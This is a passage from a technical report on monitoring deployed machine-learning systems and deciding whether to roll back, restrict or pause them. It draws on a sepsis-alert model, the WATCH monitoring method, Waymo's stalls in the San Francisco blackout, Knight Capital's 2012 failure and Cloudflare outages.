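| COVID-19 patients | 0% | 50% | | 12% |
| All alerts | | | 26% | 17% |

The share of alerts that are correct has fallen nine points, from 26% to 17%. The emergency department and the wards now produce equal numbers of alerts, which on its own would lower the share to 25%. The COVID-19 patients lower it further to 18.5%, and the decline on the wards accounts for the last 1.5 points. The emergency department's alerts are as accurate as before, so the hospital has no reason to distrust them.

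The COVID-19 group has no earlier results for comparison. If the hospital wants alerts only for bacterial sepsis, 12% is a poor result on a kind of patient the model had never seen, and looks like a limit of the model. But suppose 60% of these alerts were for patients with sepsis of any kind. If the hospital counts all of those as correct, 41% of all its alerts are now right, and the model has become much more useful. The hospital has to decide what an alert is for before anyone reads charts.

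The decline on the wards may have happened because ward patients now differ in ways that the groups don't capture, or because patients who look the same as before have become less likely to have sepsis. To tell which, the hospital can match current patients with earlier ones who had similar vital signs, test results and treatments. If the matched patients had sepsis equally often in both periods, the mix of patients within the wards has changed. If they didn't, either the right answers for similar patients have changed, or something that the records leave out has changed.

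For the office assistant, the operator can check more directly by taking formulas that graders marked right in March and running them in today's spreadsheet program. If some no longer work, the right answers have changed, and any version of the assistant from before the change is unlikely to give the new ones.

Reviewing only alerts would miss the patients whom the model should have flagged but didn't, and these patients are slow to find. At Michigan, about 2% of the patients whom version 2 did not flag developed sepsis, so a reviewer would have to read about 50 charts to find one missed case.

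*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measures both missed cases and false alarms for a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model would miss about one more case than in its original period and raise about seven more false alarms among the other 89. Similar figures for the Epic model in spring 2020 would have shown whether it had become worse.

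### How many cases to label

The formula used for the Claude Code tracker treated the earlier score as exact. Here reviewers have to estimate both rates, so for the same 80% chance of detecting a change from p₀ to p₁ at the 5% level, they need about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

cases from each period, where p̄ is the average of p₀ and p₁. Suppose 26% of a group's alerts used to be right, as at the Oregon hospital, and the hospital wants to know if that has halved to 13%, the figure at Michigan. Reviewers would need about 145 alerts from each period. Detecting a fall to 20% would take about 770.

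These numbers apply to each group separately. If the hospital tests four groups and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm overall, it can allow each test 1.25%. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 2.50, and the number of charts needed per group in each period rises from 145 to about 205. Four groups and two periods make 1,640 charts, or about 270 hours of work at ten minutes each. A hospital in a crisis would do better to start with the new group and the largest familiar one. Splitting the inputs into twenty narrow groups would make each group more uniform but leave most of them with too few labels to draw a conclusion from.

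### WATCH: two monitors side by side

When correct answers for the model's inputs arrive steadily, software can do part of this work. WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, runs one monitor on the inputs alone and another on the model's errors, and uses both to diagnose the cause.

The error monitor ranks each new error among past ones. If a model predicts a number, the error is |y − μ̂(x)|, the distance between the right answer and the prediction. The p-value is the share of past cases with a larger error, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. As in the betting test for error rates, an imaginary gambler bets against this. Each p-value multiplies the stake by

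1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1.

With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The bet is fair as long as the p-values are evenly spread, so if the alarm goes off when the money reaches 100 times the original stake, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%. The input monitor works the same way, but ranks each input by its distance from its nearest neighbors among the earlier inputs.

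When the input monitor detects a shift, WATCH starts to adjust the error monitor. It trains a classifier to distinguish past inputs from new ones, and uses it to give more weight to past cases that resemble the current ones. Suppose a hospital has records of 80 young patients and 20 old ones, and now admits only old ones. Only ten past errors are larger than the model's error on a new patient, and all ten were on old patients. Without weights, the p-value is 10/100, or 0.1, which looks slightly unusual. With all the weight on the old patients, it is 10/20, or 0.5, so the error is typical for a patient of that age.

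| Input monitor | Error monitor, after any adjustment | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No change detected |
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild input shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme input shift |
| Quiet | Alarm | Changed right answers |

Errors can rise without triggering an error monitor. WATCH gives each prediction a range that should contain the right answer, say, 90% of the time, and classifies a shift as benign if the ranges still contain it that often. In the hospital example, the model's larger errors on old patients would produce wider ranges. The average error would rise, perhaps beyond the operator's tolerance, because the hospital was now sending the model its hardest cases. An operator therefore still needs an alarm on the error rate itself.

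#### Experiments

Prinster and colleagues tested all three shifts on a US survey of medical spending. When they shifted the data towards younger, better-educated people, an ordinary monitor raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH adjusted and raised none. In the other tests, an extreme input shift set off both monitors, and changing the correct answers set off only the error monitor. These results are averages over 200 runs, so they don't show how often the diagnosis would be right in a single hospital.

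WATCH raised no alarm when the researchers brightened photographs mildly or moderately, but it raised one at the most severe level. Across several kinds of image damage, it raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary monitor.

WATCH also quickly detected changes in the correct answers. On the medical survey, it needed 116 labeled cases on average, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test with the tolerance set to zero. Results were similar on data about bicycle rentals and superconductors. But when the researchers limited how often false alarms occurred, instead of the chance of ever having one, the difference nearly disappeared on two of the three datasets. On the survey, WATCH needed 102 cases and the other test needed 111.

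#### What the diagnosis assumes

WATCH assumes that the model and everything around it are unchanged. If an update breaks the office assistant's formulas, errors rise while the inputs still look normal, so WATCH would report that the right answers had changed. The operator has to rule out a fault first, for instance with a probe set.

The diagnosis also allows for only one cause at a time. When both monitors raise an alarm, WATCH reports an extreme input shift, even if the right answers have changed too. Inputs and right answers may both have changed in spring 2020, when new kinds of patient arrived and the meaning of an alert became doubtful. Labeling by group would at least have shown whether the model still worked for patients without COVID-19.

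WATCH can also raise an alarm because it adjusted poorly to a shift in the inputs. In one simulation, it used a simple classifier that couldn't distinguish the old inputs from the new, and it raised an alarm. With a small neural network instead, it handled the same shift easily. The limit on false alarms is also approximate in practice, because WATCH compares every new case with the same set of past cases. The limit holds if that set is large enough to represent the model's normal errors, or if the operator draws a fresh set for each new case.

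### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

An input that a model can usually handle can still cause trouble when too many copies of the model meet it at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply.

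The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo (2026) told California's regulator in a filing that the first signals failed at about noon and that the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's mayor said he had phoned the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the road.

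Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Still, SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires.

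Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company wouldn't tell the city how many assistants it has for each car, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can form. Suppose ten assistants are free and each check takes a minute. They can keep up with ten requests a minute, but if 15 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, a car joining the queue will wait ten minutes for permission to proceed, even though it would have acted correctly without the check.

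Labeling a random sample of dark signals by whether the car chose the right action would probably have missed this problem, because the car's choice was usually right. The operator would also have had to measure how long each car waited, and at what time of day. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a post at Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school. Fifty stops at one jammed intersection are therefore closer to one failure than to fifty, and an analyst who treated them as independent would be far too sure of the result.

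Philip Koopman, who co-wrote *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This report treats the remote assistants as part of the served system, so the closest description is a latent fault. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller outages but failed when both the fleet and the blackout were larger.

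Waymo's fix fits this diagnosis. The company added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as having a blackout. A Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in a marked region then don't need to send requests about dark signals to a remote assistant.

In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again because several cars had caused traffic jams during a storm. They could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). That looks more like a limit of the model. An engineer could tell the two problems apart by giving one car the unusual input while the rest of the fleet was idle. A single car at a dark signal would get its confirmation promptly and drive on, but a single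 car at a flooded street would probably still be stuck.

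## Deciding whether to continue, restrict, pause or roll back

An operator usually has to act before knowing the cause for certain. Probe sets, replays and labeled samples can take hours or weeks, and if the system has a fault, users get bad answers in the meantime. Acting hastily can also do damage, because an action that fixes one cause may do nothing about another.

### Which action helps under which cause

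Besides rolling back or pausing, an operator can *restrict* the model. The model keeps running, but some kinds of request go to people or to a simpler fallback system.

| Cause | Rollback | Restriction | Lasting remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in a recent change | Removes the fault if it covers the part that changed | Helps if the fault affects only some requests | Repair the change |
| Latent fault that the older version shares | No help | Helps if the operator knows what triggers the fault | Repair the software |
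| Harmful input shift or model limit | No help, and harmful if the older version handles the new inputs worse | Helps | Retrain or replace the model |
| Changed right answers | No help | Helps on the subjects that changed | Update the model or its instructions |
| Benign input shift | No help | Unnecessary | None needed |
| Changed grader | No help | Unnecessary | Correct the grader |

A pause limits the harm from any of the first four causes, but users also lose the model's correct answers. In the invented hospital, 17% of sepsis alerts were right and half of all alerts were for COVID-19 patients. If the hospital turns off alerts for those patients only, the number of alerts halves and the share that are right rises to 22%, but it loses about 35% of its correct alerts. Pausing every alert, as Michigan did in April 2020, would lose all of them.

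A restriction works only if the operator can recognize the affected requests, which is easy with a positive COVID-19 test and harder with nested spreadsheet formulas. Some teams rely on the model's confidence. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, one engineer described returning no suggestion when the model was not confident enough. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues found that customers' own usage had caused 14.1% of the serious incidents in generative AI services. In one case, a customer's requests overloaded a service, as they would have with an older model, and engineers temporarily limited that customer's request rate.

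Going back to an older model can also do harm when the data have changed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) simulated an automatic operator on 13 data streams, eight of them real and five made by adding changes to real ones. After detecting a harmful change, the operator retrained the model, tried the new version on a fifth of the traffic and then on all of it, and returned to the old version if the new one did badly. Removing this trial, and with it every rollback, improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams. On one of them, the score (correct predictions minus a penalty for the operator's actions) rose by about 4%. With the trial in place, the operator had been rejecting many new models worth keeping.

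Those figures apply when retraining is penalized no more than a single wrong prediction. When retraining was penalized much more heavily, the full method beat all three simpler policies on four streams. Those policies were retraining after every detected change, retraining on a schedule and never retraining. The experiments also used small models that learn quickly from recent data, so they can't show how often a rollback would hurt a large language model's users.

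### How likely a fault has to be

Let p be the probability that the system has a fault that the rollback would remove. Let C_miss be the extra loss from leaving such a fault running, compared with rolling back. Let C_false be the extra loss from a needless rollback, compared with carrying on, including the engineers' time and any improvements that users lose.

The expected cost of continuing is p × C_miss, and the expected cost of rolling back is (1 − p) × C_false. Rolling back is therefore cheaper when

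p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which is the same as

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If leaving a fault running would do as much harm as a needless rollback, the operator should roll back when a fault is more likely than not. If it would do nine times as much harm, a fault probability above 10% is enough to justify rolling back.

The probability p includes only faults that the rollback would fix. If there is a 60% chance of a fault somewhere in the served system, and half of that chance comes from faults in the model, then p is 30% for a rollback of the model. In the Microsoft study, infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of the serious incidents. These problems included worn-out graphics processors, which can make a model produce gibberish, and an older model would do no better on the same hardware. Rollbacks ended 15.2% of the incidents, but might have ended more, since engineers sometimes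 chose another remedy where a rollback might also have worked.

### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose the office assistant has a fault in 5% of weeks. Its error alarm goes off in 90% of those weeks, and also in 10% of the weeks without a fault, because of chance or harder requests. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault after an alarm is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 32%.

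So two out of three alarms occur without a fault. The operator then runs a probe set that catches 80% of faults and gives a false alarm 2% of the time. The table shows what to expect over 1,000 weeks.

| | Weeks with a fault | Weeks without one | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Alarm, and the probe finds a change | 36 | 1.9 | 95% |
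| Alarm, and the probe finds nothing | 9 | 93.1 | 9% |

The calculation assumes that the alarm's errors and the probe's errors are independent. If the same LLM judge grades both and has become stricter, it can cause a false alarm in both. Rerunning the probe doesn't always help, because the probe can miss a fault like Claude Code's deletion bug every time.

The result also depends on the starting 5% chance of a fault. In the week after a major release, that starting chance might be 30%, and the same alarm would raise it to 79% before any probe.

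The next table applies the rule to four ratios of costs, starting again from 5%.

| C_miss divided by C_false | Roll back if p is above | After the alarm (32%) | If the probe finds a change (95%) | If the probe finds nothing (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 97% | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 1 | 50% | Continue | Roll back | Continue |
| 3 | 25% | Roll back | Roll back | Continue |
| 15 | 6% | Roll back | Roll back | Roll back |

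In the top and bottom rows, the probe's result can't change the decision. Once a missed fault does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless rollback, the operator should roll back after the alarm without waiting for the result. The probe can still help find the fault afterwards.

### When waiting for the probe costs too much

Even a probe that could change the decision may take too long. If a fault costs h an hour and the probe takes T hours, the expected cost of waiting for the result and then following it is

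p × (0.8 × hT + 0.2 × C_miss) + (1 − p) × 0.02 × C_false.

The first part covers the harm done during the wait and the harm from faults that the probe misses. The second covers needless rollbacks.

Suppose a needless rollback costs $10,000. A slow fault costs $1,000 an hour and would last another 30 hours if the operator did nothing, so C_miss is $30,000. A fast fault costs $10,000 an hour and would last six hours, so C_miss is $60,000. The table gives the expected cost of each choice just after the alarm.

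| Choice | Slow fault | Fast fault |
|---|---|---|
| Continue without a probe | $9,640 | $19,290 |
| Roll back at once | $6,790 | $6,790 |
| Wait two hours for the probe | $2,580 | $9,140 |

The operator should wait for any probe that takes less than about 18 hours with the slow fault, or about 65 minutes with the fast one. The operator can also roll back at once, test the withdrawn version on separate servers and restore it if it passes. A needless rollback then ends sooner and does less harm.

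These figures are for an instant rollback. The rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. If a rollback of the office assistant took that long, it would prevent only the last six hours of the 30-hour slow fault, saving $6,000. The operator should then roll back only if p is above 63%, instead of 25%. The fast fault would end before the rollback finished, so rolling back would not help. A quick partial remedy, like OpenAI's change to the system prompt, is most valuable when a full rollback is slow.

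### The case for rolling back first

Many engineers would skip most of this calculation. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes Google's practice of rolling back a new release as soon as a team finds or reasonably suspects an error in it, and investigating afterwards. Describing the problem is enough to justify the rollback.

The usual alternative to rolling back is to write and release a quick fix. Hilton argues that people make mistakes when they write code under pressure, and that at Google such fixes have often failed or made things worse. The fixed release is also a new, lightly tested version, whereas the previous version has already worked in real use.

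O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* adds that the time it takes to understand a problem is very difficult to shorten. A team with only problem-specific remedies can't help its users until it has found the cause, so the article recommends preparing remedies that work without a diagnosis. The engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* likewise said that reacting to a bug in a live model often took a long time, so some kept an old or simple model ready to take over. Several engineers in a later interview study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), also kept a fallback model.

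Hilton's advice applies only when a rollback is easy and engineers have good reason to think it is safe. A team that hasn't rolled back for a few weeks should do so for practice. Some changes also need preparation so that they can be rolled back safely. If a release adds a column to a database, the previous version may not work with the new database. Hilton recommends first releasing a version that can handle the new column but doesn't use it. If the next version fails, the team can return to this earlier version without changing the database back.

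The argument for rolling back is strongest just after a release, when a fault is likely and the operator knows what to undo. It is much weaker when complaints rise slowly and nothing obvious has changed. In spring 2026, Anthropic corrected three separate changes to Claude Code on three different dates. Undoing any one would have left users with the effects of the other two.

### Knight Capital's rollback

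A rollback can also restore an old version that is dangerous with the new inputs. On August 1, 2012, this made a disaster worse at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The system that failed was ordinary software, not a trained model. It took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the stock exchanges.

According to the US market regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), Knight had written new code for a stock-exchange program that started on the day of the failure. The code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, so orders with the flag started Power Peg on that server. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order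 was complete, so the server kept sending orders to the market without stopping.

While trading continued, Knight's staff tried to find the problem. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This did not change the incoming orders, which still carried the flag and now started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that this worsened the problem but gave no estimate of the additional loss.

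In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault ran. At that rate, disconnecting the router would have been right almost as soon as staff noticed something odd, whatever the cause. It would have worked however many servers were faulty. Staff could then have compared the eight servers to see which one was behaving differently.

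Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The account that received the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The program staff used to monitor the company's positions didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

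### A fault mistaken for an attack

Rolling back the wrong part is less dangerous but wastes time. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every few minutes, its servers receive a new file that lists the model's inputs. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the file's size. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, and much of the network began to return error pages (Cloudflare, 2025).

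The engineers first suspected a huge attack, which would have been a problem with the inputs. The errors fit this idea because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because only part of the database had the new permissions, so every five minutes the system produced either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence.

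The errors began at about 11:20 UTC. At 13:05 the engineers switched two services to an earlier version of the software that handles requests. This reduced the harm but didn't end it, because the earlier version read the same bad file. That version returned no error pages, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. The engineers then identified the file as the cause, and restoring an older copy was the quickest repair. They tested the older copy, saw the service recover and sent that copy to the whole network at 14:30.

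Mechanisms for stopping a system can fail. In one incident, Cloudflare's engineers turned off an internal testing tool with a kill switch, a control that quickly disables a rule in the company's security software. They had used the switch successfully before, but never on this kind of rule, which runs other rules. The change reached every server within seconds and triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, the fault affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles, according to Cloudflare (2025). An operator should therefore test a pause on each kind of component it might have to stop and, unless there is an emergency, apply the pause to a few servers first.

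Cloudflare has since revised its emergency procedures and says it has finished the work that would have prevented both outages.

### Alarms that people stop answering

A false alarm can also do harm later, because people may take the next alarm less seriously. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians in and around New York who received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

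If the first effect compounds, two additional reminders per visit would cut acceptance by about half. The study compared clinicians and did not vary the number of reminders, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the result, although the researchers adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had. Ignoring a reminder can also be the right decision. The study found no sign that clinicians paid less attention to new reminders as the months passed, but it could follow only six.

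More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode them more often than nurses who received fewer than ten. That study relied partly on nurses' self-reports.

In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, one engineer said that colleagues dreaded being on call because so many alerts were false. The company was working on a second model to filter alerts based on how often engineers had acted on each type before. This could reduce the number of false alerts, but if engineers had wrongly ignored one type, the model would learn to hide it. Experienced engineers in the study preferred to filter the alerts themselves, because they learned something about the system even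 from false ones.

A less sensitive alarm can therefore catch more faults. Suppose the assistant's engineers investigate only half of its 140 alarms in 1,000 weeks, chosen more or less at random. They will look into about 22 of the 50 faults. An alarm that detects only 70% of faults but has a false-alarm rate of 3% would go off in about 64 weeks, 35 of them with a fault. If the engineers investigate every one of those alarms, they will find all 35 faults.

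Between about 8 a.m. and 9:30, when the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC thought Knight could have prevented the losses by including the emails in its monitoring.

### Agreeing on thresholds and who decides

The costs in the decision rule are easier to estimate calmly before an incident than during one. For the office assistant, the operator might agree on these rules:

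- If the error alarm goes off within three days of a release and the probe set confirms a change, the engineer on call rolls back the release without asking anyone.
- If the alarm goes off with no recent change, engineers run the probe set and graders check a random sample of each type of request.
- If more than 40% of the graded answers to one type are wrong, those requests go to people until engineers know why.
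- If an answer could cause serious harm and nobody can tell which requests are affected, the engineer on call pauses the assistant.

The exact thresholds for these decisions depend on the service. Writing them down shows the operator what to build, since a rule about restricting one type of request is useless if the software can't restrict that type separately.

Someone on duty must have the authority to act. Google's *Incident Response* recommends a clear line of command, defined roles and a running record of what people have tried. Without that record, two engineers who each undo a different change will find it hard to tell which one helped. In a hospital, the decision also needs a clinician, because engineers may not know what staff will do without the model's alerts. Wong and colleagues write that hospitals using AI have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable its alerts quickly,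 and suggest that hospitals' AI governance bodies could help with monitoring.

The operator should also decide in advance when normal operation may resume. Sadeghian and colleagues use different rules depending on what caused the rollback. If their system rolls back because the incoming data are corrupt, it may not retrain until it has seen 200 clean records in a row or a long waiting period has ended. If it rolls back because the new model did badly, the wait is shorter, and the system can retrain early if accuracy drops sharply and enough right answers are available. On a stream the researchers added after seeing their main results, these rules let the system resume adapting where a single fixed wait did not.

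### Checking that the action worked

A problem ending after a rollback is weak evidence that the rollback ended it. In the Microsoft study, 19.7% of the serious incidents in generative AI services resolved on their own. Recovery after an alarm is particularly misleading, because an alarm due to chance usually follows an unlucky run of errors, and the next readings will probably be better. Suppose the office assistant's operator rolls back after all 140 alarms, and the 95 without a fault were all due to chance. The error rate will return to normal nearly every time, so the operator could conclude that rollbacks almost always work, although only 45 of them removed a fault.

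If the harm is mild enough, the operator can get much better evidence by rolling back only half of the servers at first. The other half is then a concurrent control, and grading answers from both halves will show whether the rollback helped. If the harm is too serious for that, the operator can roll back all the servers, then run the withdrawn version on separate servers and send the probe set to both versions.

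After a rollback, engineers should also watch the rest of the system for a while. When Cloudflare restored the good file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded its customer dashboard for most of an hour. At Knight, a count of the orders leaving each server would have shown within moments that removing the new code had made things worse.

If the symptom remains after a rollback, the operator should look elsewhere for the cause and restore the newer version, unless there is another reason to suspect it. If the symptom disappears, the defect is still in the newer version, and the next release will probably contain it too unless someone finds it. Before rolling back, engineers should save the logs, the settings and some of the failed requests so they can reproduce the fault later.
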